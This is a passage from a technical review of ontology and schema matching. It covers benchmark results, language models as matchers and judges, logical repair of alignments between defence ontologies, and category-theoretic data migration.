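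When the researchers checked the proposals by hand, 97% of the 199 that only LogMap had made on this task were correct, though a majority vote would have rejected them. But on another task, which paired the NATO model with an ontology of building equipment, only 5% of LogMap's 38 unique proposals were correct. Between 67% and 94% of the proposals shared by at least two families were correct, depending on the task. Agreement between matchers is therefore fairly good evidence that a pair is correct, but a lack of agreement is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

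The checked pairs now form a partial reference list. It contains only pairs that at least one matcher found, so correspondences that all of them missed do not lower the matchers' scores. The researchers therefore chose not to publish precision and recall figures. OAEI (2026) includes the eight tasks as a new track in its 2026 campaign.

### What the 2025 campaign found

The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems. Matcha won the anatomy test with an F1 of 0.941. It mostly extends older methods. Silva, Faria and colleagues write in *Matcha results in OAEI 2025* that it includes all the key algorithms of AgreementMakerLight. Agent-OM, which uses commercial language models, came second with 0.92. The conference ontologies are much smaller but differ more in how their designers modelled the subject. The best F1 there was 0.65, against 0.56 for a baseline that only compares spelling.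 Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues see little substantial progress by the top systems on the schema-matching tests.

Results were far worse on a new track that asks for the relation as well as the pair. None of the five participating systems reached an average F1 of 0.20. On the product catalogues in this track, the best average was 0.09. The reference list for two of these catalogues, GPC and UNSPSC, helps explain the low scores. It has 255 equal pairs, 1,627 in which one category is broader than the other, and 17,738 in which the categories merely overlap. A matcher that looks only for equal concepts would miss about 99% of these relations.

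Confidence values were also unreliable. In a test on ontologies for recycling and reuse, all of Matcha's highest-confidence pairs were false, and most of LogMap's lowest-confidence pairs were correct. Accepting the highest-confidence pairs without review would therefore have introduced errors from Matcha.

### Language models as generators and judges

A language model can generate candidates from two lists of concepts, or judge pairs that another program has proposed. Judging every possible pair soon takes a lot of computation, since the anatomy test alone has about nine million pairs. *Schemora* (2025) first narrows down the candidates with a search, unlike an earlier method it describes, which had GPT-4 check every combination of columns.

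Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to match hospital databases to a common medical schema. The model's answers can change with the order of the columns, so they asked three times with the columns shuffled and took a majority vote. They then swapped the two schemas and did the same again. On real hospital data, F1 was 0.47 in one direction and 0.54 in the other. Keeping only the matches found in both directions raised F1 to 0.64, while COMA, an older rule-based matcher, reached at most 0.16. But on synthetic patient records, the same filter cut recall from 0.95 to about 0.55 and F1 from 0.70 to 0.62.

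Errors can spread when there are more than two tables. *SINT-Flow* (Korini, 2026) merges many tables into one schema by grouping columns that match directly or through a third column, so a single false match can merge two groups and remove an attribute from the schema. To prevent this, a language model reviews each new match unless other matches already support it. The test used GPT-5.2 and Qwen-3.6-27B on 93 tables in 10 tasks. The full method reached an F1 of 0.84, and the review step improved F1 by at least 10% for both models.

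The OAEI results also suggest that language models are useful judges. LogMapLLM, a version of LogMap that consults a language model, raised precision on the anatomy test from 0.917 to 0.964, while recall barely changed. But the benefit depends on how often the judge is wrong, and another OAEI test measures this effect by simulating judges with different error rates. On the conference ontologies, a matcher called ALIN had an F1 of 0.665 without a judge, 0.79 with a perfect judge, and 0.708 with one that was wrong 10% of the time. With a judge that was wrong 30% of the time, its F1 was 0.574, lower than without a judge.

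The damage is so large because most of the pairs that ALIN submits to the judge are false. If about one pair in eight is correct, as the figures imply, a judge that errs 30% of the time will accept far more false pairs than true ones. Only 24% of the pairs it accepted were correct. ALIN's F1 was 0.842 when measured against this judge's own answers, so a developer who used the same judge for both matching and evaluation would think that the matcher had improved. The simulated errors were random, whereas a language model's errors probably cluster around names that look alike, which could make them harder to notice.

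A judge also cannot choose a candidate that the search never found. Monka, Anantharam and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models*, tested matching 120 records to a catalogue of about 12,000 entries, where the most similar-looking entry was always wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 was between 0.08 and 0.32, depending on how it received the records. F1 rose to 0.66 when a filter first removed entries with incompatible units or identifiers. In a harder version of the test, Magneto, a leading matcher, had the right entry among its first 50 candidates only 17% of the time, and its F1 was 0.02. The test used individual records, but columns can have the same problem. For example, comparing names cannot distinguish a "premium" per month from a "premium" per year.

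How the model receives an ontology also matters. Rovai asked Claude Opus 4 to identify the relations in nine ontologies. This task differs from matching, but a matcher that uses structure needs the same information. The model's F1 was 0.431 with only lists of names, 0.323 with the full ontology files, and 0.717 with a tool for querying the files. Each figure comes from a single run.

Good results on public tests may not carry over to private data. According to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), Macilenti and colleagues applied a prompting method from the OAEI tests to a larger, unpublished alignment in a 2024 study. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs where one concept was broader than the other. Macilenti and colleagues attributed the drop to those pairs and to the larger number of candidates.

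### Concepts with no counterpart

The typical silent loss in matching is a forced match, where the matcher pairs a concept that has no counterpart with an unrelated one. Suppose insurer A divides its costs into repairs, injuries and courtesy cars, while insurer B uses repairs, injuries and legal fees. One-to-one selection correctly matches repairs with repairs and injuries with injuries. Without a minimum score, it also pairs courtesy cars with legal fees, because they are the only categories left. A's courtesy car costs are then added to B's legal fees. The data loads without an error because both columns hold amounts of money, and a round trip doesn't reveal the mistake because it returns every figure to its original column.

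Concepts without a counterpart are common. The hospital data that Buss and colleagues used has 268 source columns but only 155 correct matches, so at least 113 columns match nothing. A matcher that had to give one answer for every column would make at least 113 false matches. *ConStruM* (2026) studies this forced-choice setting. The setting is reasonable for comparing methods if every column has a counterpart, but a system that must match every column should not run unsupervised on new data.

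*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well matchers handle concepts that have no equivalent in the target ontology. The researchers started with medical and food ontologies whose equivalent concepts were already known, then deleted some of the equivalents from the target, so that the correct answer became the deleted concept's parent, with the relation "broader". In the test on drug terms, GPT-4.1-mini was given the five most similar concepts. It found the right equivalent 98.1% of the time when there was one, but found the right broader concept only 2.6% of the time when the equivalent was missing.

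Part of the problem is that the right parent may not be among the five candidates. When the researchers added the candidates' parents, grandparents and children and asked the model to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 28.9%. Their own system, AgentMap, which moves up the hierarchy one level at a time when it finds no equivalent, reached 37.8%. The results do not separate false claims of equivalence from wrong choices of parent, so we cannot tell how many failures were forced matches. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, but Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model of similar age, did no better in the same system.

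AgentMap can itself force a match. Its first prompt lets the model answer "none", but if the search for a broader concept fails, the last prompt requires the model to choose one of the concepts it has seen. The program also reports an equivalence if a label or synonym is identical on both sides, even when the model found only a broader concept. This rule would equate the two insurers' "claim" classes.

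A matcher should therefore be able to return "none" at every stage, including the last. Monka and colleagues let the model reject all candidates and report "no confident match". Recording a broader concept is often better than returning nothing, as long as the match is labelled as broader. If insurer B has a category for "other costs", it can record courtesy cars there and still get its totals right, but it must not send everything in that category back to A as courtesy cars.

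Developers can measure false matches on their own vocabularies by deleting concepts whose counterparts they know, as Song and colleagues did, and counting how often the matcher still reports an equivalent for those counterparts. An F1 score does not show this rate separately, and the score depends on how many concepts in the test lack a counterpart. If the evaluation includes only concepts that have a counterpart, a matcher that never returns "none" can still get a perfect score.

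## Testing correspondences with logic

We can test a matcher's candidates by treating them as axioms. "Equal" then means that A's class and B's class have the same members, while "narrower" means only that every member of A's class belongs to B's. We merge these axioms with the two ontologies and run a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from a set of axioms. Its output shows what anyone who loads the alignment must accept, including conclusions that neither ontology's designers intended.

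### Consistency, coherence and conservativity

A merged ontology is consistent if all its axioms and records could be true together. Suppose insurer A has a class "write-off" that contains claim 17. Insurer B has the classes "total loss" and "repairable", and a disjointness axiom stating that no claim can be in both. An alignment correctly equates "write-off" with "total loss" but wrongly makes "write-off" a subclass of "repairable" as well. Claim 17 would then have to be both a total loss and repairable, so the merged ontology is inconsistent.

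Coherence is stricter because it requires that the axioms not force any named class to be empty. If we remove claim 17 from the example, the contradiction disappears because the axioms can all be true as long as there are no write-offs. The merge now passes a consistency check, but "write-off" and "total loss" can never have a member. The mistake appears only when someone records the first write-off.

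An alignment is conservative if merging the two ontologies through it adds no new subclass claims within either one. Suppose B has separate classes for "fire claim" and "theft claim", while A has a single class, "fire and theft claim". The alignment correctly makes B's "fire claim" narrower than A's class, but wrongly equates A's class with B's "theft claim". The merged ontology then implies that every fire claim is a theft claim. The merge is coherent, since the axioms allow a claim to be both, but "theft claim" now covers more than it did in B.

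Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini, in *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, show how such a change can make a query return wrong results. In their oil and gas project, engineers wrote queries in the vocabulary of one ontology, while the data was linked to another. The alignment made an exploration wellbore a kind of exploration well, although a wellbore only belongs to a well. A query for all wells would therefore also return exploration wellbores, without raising an error.

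No algorithm can decide in general whether a merge changes what can be inferred within any of the ontologies. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) notes this for OWL, the standard web language for ontologies. Researchers therefore usually compare only the subclass relations between named classes. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* points out that a new subclass relation is a real change of meaning, but that finding none does not rule out other changes.

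### A merge that emptied a hundred classes

These tests can differ greatly in practice. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) applied all three tests to ontologies used in defence. The Information Exchange Standard (IES) is the vocabulary UK defence and security systems use to exchange information about people, events and places. The Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM) underlies the UK's National Digital Twin, a planned network of connected models of buildings and infrastructure. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a small, very general ontology that US and NATO defence projects build on. Nobody had previously published an alignment between IES and HQDM.

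HQDM is incoherent on its own because 39 of its 229 classes cannot have any members, including "employment", "ownership", "asset" and "participant". HQDM's original format treats a relationship, such as employment, as a thing in its own right. The OWL version adds disjointness axioms that conflict with this, so some classes fall under two classes that are declared disjoint. A consistency check does not reveal the problem. Any statement about all the members of an empty class is true, so a correspondence that makes such a class narrower than another gives the agents no information.

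Rovai compiled 17 correspondences between IES and HQDM by hand. Four were warnings about misleading pairs, and the other 13 were close matches, ten between classes and three between properties. When Rovai turned these 13 into equivalences and merged the ontologies, the result was consistent, but 100 more classes had become empty, among them "accused", "witness" and "arresting officer". The merged ontology also had 218 new subclass claims within IES, including that every investigation is a state.

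A single correspondence caused all 100 empty classes. It equated IES's "event participant" with HQDM's "participant", which was already empty. A class equated with an empty class becomes empty too, as do all its subclasses. When Rovai instead linked "event participant" to HQDM's broader class "state", no classes became newly empty.

### Searching for the right direction

The expert's list recorded which classes were close to each other, but not whether one was broader than the other. Rovai's repair method, orientation search, treats the direction of each correspondence as the unknown:

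1. Run the reasoner on the two ontologies without any correspondences and note which classes are already empty.
2. For each pair, add only the forward claim that every member of the IES class belongs to the HQDM class. If this empties another class or adds a subclass claim within either ontology, replace the HQDM class with its parent and try again. Drop the pair if the only parent left is the class of everything.
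3. For each pair whose original forward claim survived, try adding the reverse. If the merge still passes, treat the two as equivalent. If not, keep only the forward claim and record what the reverse would have implied.

The search took about two minutes on a laptop and produced 21 axioms, with no newly empty classes and no new subclass claims within either ontology. Five class pairs and all three property pairs became equivalences, which account for 16 of the axioms. Another is the weakened link from "event participant" to "state". The other four class pairs hold in one direction only:

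| IES class | Broader HQDM class | New subclass claims if reversed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Individual | 104 | Every arrest is an entity |
| State | State | 109 | Every arrest is a state |
| Particular period | Period of time | 5 | Every period of time is a particular period |
| Period of time | Period of time | 1 | Every possible world is a period of time |

In two of these pairs, the names are identical but the HQDM class is broader. The first row comes from a real disagreement between the standards, because HQDM counts activities as individuals while IES keeps events and entities apart. If every HQDM individual were an IES entity, every arrest would be an IES entity too. An alignment that records only a confidence value for the pair would not show this.

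The search never revisits a claim it has accepted, so taking the pairs in a different order might yield a larger safe set.

### Repair by deletion

The usual way to repair an alignment is to delete correspondences. For each empty class, a program can find the smallest groups of axioms that make it empty, then remove at least one correspondence from each group. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) describes two common aims, which are to remove as few correspondences as possible or to remove those with the lowest total confidence. Searching two large ontologies in full for the best repair is usually too slow. Working on small parts is faster but deletes more correspondences. Solimando and colleagues note that many systems save time by using incomplete reasoning, which may leave some classes empty.

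Deletion suits the write-off example because the link between "write-off" and "repairable" is false in both directions. In the fire and theft example, however, deletion loses something true whichever link is removed. The link from "fire claim" is correct, and the equivalence with "theft claim" is half correct, since every theft claim is a fire and theft claim. Replacing the equivalence with a one-way link that keeps the correct half removes the false conclusion and leaves both of B's classes connected to A's.

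Changing directions can also discard safe claims if the only aim is to pass the tests. Rovai gave the repair tool of LogMap, the matcher described earlier, the ten class pairs as equivalences. The tool kept all ten pairs and its output passed both tests, but it turned every equivalence into a one-way claim from HQDM to IES. Orientation search had found five of these equivalences safe, so the tool discarded five safe claims from IES to HQDM.

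LogMap also kept the claim that every HQDM individual is an IES entity, which orientation search had rejected. The claim causes no detectable problem by itself, because IES has no disjointness axioms and LogMap had dropped the forward claims that would have exposed it. Orientation search avoids this by starting from the expert's forward claims, so the quality of its result depends on the choice of starting direction.

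### Two meanings of "event"

Rovai also ran LogMap and a lighter variant, LogMapLt, without the expert's list. LogMap proposed 24 correspondences and LogMapLt 36, but each found only three of the ten class pairs. When read as axioms, LogMap's proposals emptied 87 more classes and added 103 subclass claims within the ontologies. LogMapLt's proposals emptied 214 and added 112. LogMap repairs its own output, but its simplified logic misses some conflicts. The test used a 2021 version with default settings, so a newer or better-tuned version might do better.

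Both matchers equated IES's "event" with HQDM's "event". In IES, an event lasts for some time and has participants, as an arrest does. In HQDM, an event is an instant that marks a boundary in time and has no participants. The right counterpart for an IES event is HQDM's "activity". LogMap's alignment also implied that every HQDM activity is an HQDM event, which would make activities instantaneous even though they take time.

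Two language models made the same mistake, choosing "event" as the counterpart of "event". Rovai asked Qwen3-Coder-30B, and a version of it fine-tuned on IES, to choose the best counterpart for a class from a list of candidates or to answer that there was none. The original model got 6 of 12 questions right and the fine-tuned one got 7, but fine-tuning on the IES vocabulary did not correct the "event" mistake. Twelve questions are too few to rank the two models, and results from small models of a single family are weak evidence about stronger ones.

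This comparison makes the reasoner look better than it should. Orientation search had the right answer for "event" because the expert's list already paired it with "activity", while the matchers and language models had to find the counterpart themselves.

### When the target is wrong

Orientation search can correct a correspondence that is too strong, but not one that points to the wrong part of the target ontology, as happened with BFO. IES and HQDM treat a ship as extended in time as well as in space, so the ship includes its whole existence from launch to scrapping. BFO separates continuants, which persist through time, from occurrents, which unfold over time. A ship is a continuant and a voyage is an occurrent, and a disjointness axiom rules out anything being both.

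Rovai placed the things IES describes among BFO's occurrents because they are extended in time. Rovai's links made IES's "element" and "state" narrower than BFO's "occurrent", and IES's "event" narrower than BFO's "process". The obvious counterpart for IES's "entity" is BFO's "material entity". The table shows how many IES classes each choice of counterpart for "entity" leaves empty.

| Link for IES's "entity" | Other three links | IES classes emptied |
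|---|---|---|
| Equal to "material entity" | Absent | 0 |
| Equal to "material entity" | Present | 101 |
| Narrower than "material entity" | Present | 100 |
| Narrower than "history" | Present | 0 |

Material entities are continuants, so combined with the other links, this one would make every IES entity both a continuant and an occurrent. The link causes no contradiction on its own, so a test has to cover the whole alignment.

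Weakening the equivalence to a one-way link fixes the problem for only one class. Linking to a broader class doesn't help either. The classes above "material entity" are "independent continuant" and "continuant", which have the same problem, and then BFO's "entity", which covers everything, so a link to it adds no information.

The solution is BFO's class "history". A history is the sum of everything that happens to a material entity. The class falls under occurrents, so a search that only moves up the hierarchy from "material entity" never reaches it. Rovai chose it by hand and used the reasoner to confirm that it was safe. The alignment also adds a relation from each material entity to its history, so that software can get from the ship in BFO to the ship in IES. Rovai suggests extending the search to propose targets from anywhere in the other ontology and test each one.

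### Alignments that preserve verdicts

In some exchanges, the agents mainly need to agree on whether two rules conflict. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, study this problem in ODRL, a web standard for writing data-sharing policies. In their example, the Bavarian State Library allows manuscripts to be accessed from within Europe, and an archive in France requests access. They interpret each constraint as the set of concepts that satisfy it, so "within Europe" becomes Europe and every place in it. Two constraints are compatible if their sets overlap and conflict if they do not. If a constraint uses a term that the system's knowledge base does not contain, the verdict is normally "unknown".

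The library and the archive use different lists of places. Mustafa and colleagues define an alignment α from one knowledge base to another by four conditions:

- Different concepts have different counterparts.
- x falls under y in the first knowledge base exactly when α(x) falls under α(y) in the second.
- If x and y are disjoint, so are α(x) and α(y).
- If α covers a concept named in a constraint, it also covers everything under that concept.

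If α covers every concept in both constraints' sets, a conflict in the first system remains a conflict in the second. If a constraint names a concept without a counterpart, the verdict becomes "unknown", so the receiver knows the translation is incomplete.

The fourth condition prevents false conflicts. Suppose "motor injury claim" falls under both "motor claim" and "injury claim". One rule applies to motor claims and another to injury claims, and they are compatible because a motor injury claim satisfies both. If the alignment covers the two broader classes but leaves out "motor injury claim", the translated sets have nothing in common, and the receiver reports a false conflict.

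This condition excludes many constraints. Suppose one list includes Bavaria and the other contains only countries. Bavaria has no counterpart, and it is part of Germany, so the alignment cannot cover constraints that name Bavaria, Germany or Europe, and they all become "unknown".

The condition also protects only constraints of the form "this concept or anything under it". Suppose one rule requires a country other than Germany and another requires a country other than France. Spain satisfies both. But the definition requires the receiver to consider only concepts that have counterparts. If only Germany and France have them, the receiver finds no country that satisfies both rules, which is a false conflict. Mustafa and colleagues found no false conflicts in their 23 alignment tests, but an alignment for exclusions also needs to cover every remaining concept.

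An alignment can also preserve verdicts without preserving reference. One that swaps France and Germany could still meet all four conditions, as with the earlier swap of "approve" and "reject".

### Equivalence within a particular exchange

So far, each correspondence has been either right or wrong for the two ontologies as a whole. The information-flow account makes it depend on which cases the agents connect. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer, in *IF-Map*, illustrate this with words for flowing water. English distinguishes a river from a stream by size. In French, a *fleuve* flows into the sea and a *rivière* into another river. The two speakers pair up examples that they agree are of the same kind:

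| Paired examples | River | Stream | Fleuve | Rivière |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi and Rhône | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ohio and Saône | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Captina and Roubion | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Every *fleuve* in the examples is also a river, and every stream is also a *rivière*, but neither holds in reverse. Both conclusions depend on which examples are included. A small watercourse that runs into the sea would refute both, because it would be both a stream and a *fleuve*.

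The account builds on a theory by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman. It describes each community by a classification, which consists of a set of instances, a set of types and a record of which instance has which type. A link from classification A to classification B consists of two functions. One, f, sends A's types to B's types, and the other, g, sends B's instances back to A's instances. For every type t in A and every instance b in B, they must satisfy:

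g(b) has type t in A if and only if b has type f(t) in B.

In the river example, A is the English speaker's classification and B is the table of pairs. The function f sends "river" to the column for rivers, and g picks the English speaker's example from each pair. A similar link connects the French speaker to the same table, and the relations between English and French words follow from the table.

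In another example, Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer compare British and American ministries by matching three of their responsibilities: passports, immigration control and promoting relations abroad. In their data, the US State Department has every one of these responsibilities that the UK Foreign Office has, and the UK Home Office has every one that the US Justice Department has. The reverse is false for both pairs because the State Department handles American passports and the Home Office issues British ones.

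If we remove passports from the exchange, the four ministries form two equivalent pairs. Two agents that handle only immigration cases could safely treat "Home Office" and "Justice Department" as equivalent, but this would no longer be safe if they received a passport application. An alignment should therefore record the kinds of cases for which it holds.

### What a reasoner cannot detect

Gruninger and Kopena argue that automated translation requires ontologies with a deeper formal grounding than most have. When ontologies have few axioms, little in them can contradict a wrong correspondence. In the survey of defence ontologies described earlier, the matcher Matcha proposed 776 correspondences between a NATO data model and an ontology of building equipment. No other matcher proposed 662 of these, and *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* estimates that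 only about 2% of those were correct. Yet the roughly 650 wrong ones did not make it logically impossible for any class to have members, probably in part because the NATO model has no disjointness axioms.

Correspondences that fail the test may still be correct. For the cybersecurity ontologies STIX and D3FEND, the correspondences the researchers had checked by hand emptied 70% of the classes. The researchers attribute this to conflicts in how the ontologies model their subject. Two concepts may refer to the same things even though their designers wrote incompatible axioms about them.

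One remedy is to add axioms. Solimando and colleagues treat two classes in the same ontology as disjoint unless one is a subclass of the other or they share a subclass. Many unwanted subclass relations then show up as empty classes, which existing repair tools can handle. But the added axioms are guesses and can be wrong. For example, an insurer may receive claims that involve both fire and theft even if its ontology has no class for them.

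The other remedy is for people to read the definitions. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, a later study by Rovai, measured how much this adds to an automatic check. It aligned IES with 13 other ontologies, 12 of which shared some classes with it. The matcher's raw proposals added 526 subclass claims within the ontologies. A program then compared the classes above each matched pair and weakened any correspondence they didn't support. This removed all 526 claims without deleting a correspondence, whereas human review alone left 73.

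The program missed a different kind of error. In IES, "element" is one of the most general classes, while in one building ontology it means a building component. In that ontology, a building is a zone, and no zone can be a component. Equating the two "element" classes therefore left IES's "building" class empty. The reviewer noticed the difference in meaning and rejected the match. With both steps, 11 of the 12 pairs passed the tests for coherence and conservativity.

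HQDM was the exception, because a match with its empty class "asset" emptied 52 IES classes. The same alignment also equated the two meanings of "event". No axiom in either ontology forbids that, so neither the program nor the reasoner caught it. The match also passed the human review, although Rovai's earlier study had singled out "event" as a false friend.

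## Moving data through a mapping: what category theory guarantees

An alignment that passes the logical tests still needs an executable mapping to move data, and several mappings may fit the same correspondences. Suppose a delivery company's agent A keeps one table of 3 couriers and another of 4 customers, while agent B has a single table of persons. Treating "courier" and "customer" as narrower than "person" is logically consistent, but B can end up with 7, 6, 12 or 1 persons, depending on the mapping and on what A has recorded. Category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, explains each of these results and shows when A can get its own data back.

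### Schemas as categories

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end form a path, every object has a trivial path to itself, and we can declare two paths equal. Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, describes databases in these terms. Each table is an object, and each column is an arrow to the table that holds its values. In one of his examples, every employee has a manager and a department, and every department has a secretary. He declares two pairs of paths equal, so an employee's manager must work in the same department as the employee, and a department's secretary must work in that department.

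The data assigns each table a set of rows and each column a function that sends every row to exactly one row of another table. If employee 101's manager is 103, the first equation requires both to have the same department. Mathematicians call this assignment a set-valued functor. A functor is a map between categories that preserves their structure, and this one goes from the schema to the category of sets and functions.

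A schema mapping F is also a functor, from A's schema to B's. It sends each of A's tables to one of B's tables and each column to a path, and paths that are equal in A must stay equal in B. This condition catches some mistakes. Spivak points out that an operational landline phone is in the region its area code indicates, while a mobile phone may be anywhere. A schema for landlines can therefore contain a path equation that is false for mobiles. If we send "landline" to "mobile phone" and each column to the one with the same name, the equation fails in the mobile phone schema, so the mapping is not a functor.

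### Three ways to move the data

In the courier example, F sends both "courier" and "customer" to "person". Every schema mapping defines three operations on data, called Δ, Σ and Π (delta, sigma and pi).

Δ moves data from B to A, the opposite direction to F. It fills each table in A with the rows of the table in B that F maps it to. If J is B's data and t is one of A's tables, then Δ(J)(t) = J(F(t)). When B has 7 persons, A receives 7 couriers and 7 customers, because the same 7 people fill both tables.

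Σ and Π both move data from A to B. Σ puts the rows of the two tables together, which gives 3 + 4 = 7 persons. Π pairs every courier with every customer, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 rows. In *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration*, Spivak and Wisnesky (2015) match Δ, Π and Σ to three familiar database operations, which are projection (selecting columns), join and union, respectively.

The 12 rows are in a table called "person", but each represents a pair of people. They would help in deciding which courier should visit which customer, but wouldn't work as a list of people. *Grain Theory* (2026) proposes a separate check for this kind of error, which uses the definition of a transformation to determine the level of detail each row of the result represents.

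Now suppose that one individual is both a courier and a customer, and that A records this in a third table, "both", whose single row points to one courier and one customer. F sends this table to "person" too, and its two columns to the trivial path on "person", so the row and the two rows it points to must all become the same person. The results change as follows.

| A's data | Persons under Σ | Persons under Π |
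|---|---|---|
| 3 couriers, 4 customers | 7 | 12 |
| The same, with one individual recorded as both | 6 | 1 |

Σ now merges the two rows for that individual. Π keeps a courier and a customer only if a row of "both" links them, and there is just one such row.

Σ merges two people only when the data or the equations require it, while Π can combine people on weaker grounds. In an example from Spivak, one table lists three people with their social security numbers, and another lists four people with their salaries. Both tables include first and last names. Σ produces seven rows, while Π produces two, for Sue Smith and Alice Jones, because only those names appear in both tables. If the tables described two different women called Sue Smith, Π would give one of them the other's salary.

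### Comparing data before and after a round trip

*Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (2020) explains that Σ and Π deserve special attention because they come close to inverting Δ, which has no inverse in general. Δ always has both a left adjoint, Σ, and a right adjoint, Π.

To define adjoints we need a way to compare two databases on the same schema. A homomorphism sends each row of the first to a row in the same table of the second, in a way that respects all the columns. For any data I of A's and J of B's, the adjunctions are two exact matches:

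- Homomorphisms from Σ(I) to J correspond one-to-one to homomorphisms from I to Δ(J).
- Homomorphisms from Δ(J) to I correspond one-to-one to homomorphisms from J to Π(I).

We can check both by counting. Suppose B has n persons. A homomorphism from Σ(I) to J chooses one of the n for each of 7 rows, so there are n⁷ of them. A homomorphism from I to Δ(J) chooses one for each of 3 couriers and one for each of 4 customers, which gives n³ × n⁴, the same number. For the second match, we choose a courier and a customer for each person, which gives 3ⁿ × 4ⁿ on one side and 12ⁿ on the other, again the same number.

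The matches also provide a standard way to compare data before and after a round trip. If J is Σ(I), the homomorphism from Σ(I) to itself that leaves everything in place matches a homomorphism from I to Δ(Σ(I)), that is, from A's original data to the data that comes back from B. This second homomorphism is called the unit of the adjunction. The counit compares the data in a round trip that starts with B, and runs from Σ(Δ(J)) to J. With Π, the unit runs from J to Π(Δ(J)) and the counit from Δ(Π(I)) to I.

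| Starting data | Round trip | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 couriers, 4 customers | Σ, then Δ | 7 couriers, 7 customers | Each original row goes to its own copy |
| A: 3 couriers, 4 customers | Π, then Δ | 12 couriers, 12 customers | Each returned row goes to the courier or customer in its pair |
| B: 7 persons | Δ, then Σ | 14 persons | Both copies of a person go to the original |
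| B: 7 persons | Δ, then Π | 49 persons | Each person goes to the pair made of that person twice |

In the first row of the table, the unit sends the 3 couriers to 3 different rows, so none were lost or merged. The other 4 of the 7 returned couriers match no original courier, because they are customers who were labeled "courier" on the way back. A program can list these 4 rows, which gives A more information than a report that the round trip failed. The failure doesn't mean that Σ was wrong on the way out, since every courier and customer is a person.

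The three operations are functors, so they carry homomorphisms along with the data. When A hires a fourth courier, there is a homomorphism from its old data to its new data. Σ turns this into a homomorphism from B's old table of 7 persons to its new table of 8, so B can add the newcomer and still match each old row to its row in the new table.

### When the original data comes back

In the plain set-valued model, Σ followed by Δ is guaranteed to return A's data if and only if F is fully faithful. This means that for any two of A's tables, F matches the paths from the first to the second one-to-one with the paths between their counterparts in B's schema, counting paths declared equal as one.

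The proof uses a formula for Σ. *Algebraic Databases* (Schultz, Spivak and colleagues, 2016) gives its general form. Every row that Σ puts into B's table d can be written as a pair (x, p), where x is a row in some table t in A and p is a path from F(t) to d. We can read the pair as "start at x and follow p". If p begins with the counterpart of one of A's columns, we can take that first step in A's data instead and still get the same row.

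Now let d be F(u), the counterpart of A's table u. If F is fully faithful, p corresponds to exactly one path in A's schema from t to u. Following that path from x leads to a row that A already has in u. So the rows that Δ returns to u match the original rows one to one, with none added, lost or merged.

The courier mapping fails this condition because A's schema has no path from "customer" to "courier", while B's schema has one between their counterparts. Both tables map to "person", and every table has a trivial path to itself. Each customer combined with this path gives a person, and Δ puts every person into the courier table. Adding the table "both" does not help, because A still has no path from "customer" to "courier". The round trip now returns six rows in each of A's three tables, so everyone is recorded as both a customer and a courier.

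B could solve the problem by adding tables for couriers and customers, each with a column that points to "person". F then sends "courier" to "courier" and "customer" to "customer". Neither schema has a path between the two, so F is fully faithful. Σ produces 3 couriers, 4 customers and 7 persons, and Δ returns exactly the original data.

Even this perfect round trip can hide an error, because it compares A's data only with itself. If one individual is on both lists and A has not recorded that, B has 7 persons when there are really 6.

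The guarantee also covers only data that starts in A. Suppose B has three more people who are neither couriers nor customers. Δ drops them because A has no place for them, and Σ cannot restore them. Spivak notes that the round trips work in both directions when F is an equivalence of categories, which roughly means that the two schemas can hold the same information. In his example, one schema has a single table of people and the other splits it into two. Two extra columns link each half of a record to the other half, and path equations require these links to undo each other. Without these links, the two halves of a record would be separate rows, and Σ would list each person twice.

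### Values that the source does not have

The original data comes back only "up to isomorphism", so row identifiers may change. This is harmless when the identifiers are arbitrary, but not when they are names. *Algebraic Data Integration* (Schultz and Wisnesky, 2015) shows that the original model treats a table of Alice, Bob and Sue as the same as a table of Amy, Bill and Susan. A round trip could therefore rename every customer and still count as returning the original data. Later versions of the theory separate identifiers from attributes, which are fixed values such as text and numbers, and require homomorphisms to leave attributes unchanged.

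B may have an attribute for which A has no value. Suppose A records a vehicle for each courier and an address for each customer, while B records both for every person. Σ fills the gaps with placeholders, which Spivak calls Skolem variables, one for each courier's address and one for each customer's vehicle. B can later replace a placeholder with a real value, or record that two placeholders are equal without knowing their value. The seven persons have seven placeholders in total. If A records that one individual is both courier and customer, the merged row has a real vehicle and a real address, which leaves six persons and five placeholders.

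Π needs no placeholders, since each pair has a courier's vehicle and a customer's address. This makes its output look better than it is. In an example by Schultz and Wisnesky, one table has the names and salaries of three people, and the other has three ages. Σ combines them into six rows with gaps. Π produces nine complete rows, in which Alice appears three times, twice aged 20 and once aged 30. A check for missing values would flag only Σ's output.

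Schultz and colleagues prove that Σ adds no unknown values exactly when, for every table t in A's schema, the attributes that can be read from t correspond one-to-one to those that can be read from F(t) in B's schema. These include attributes reached through links to other tables. The courier mapping fails this condition because only a vehicle can be read from a courier, while both a vehicle and an address can be read from a person.

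Σ may also have to create whole rows. In another of their examples, the target schema adds a table of teams, and its equations put every employee on the same team as their manager. The source has seven employees and no teams. Σ creates four teams, each with an unknown colour. Two are in the same department, because that department has two people who manage themselves and the data doesn't establish that they share a team. The four teams therefore may not match the actual teams.

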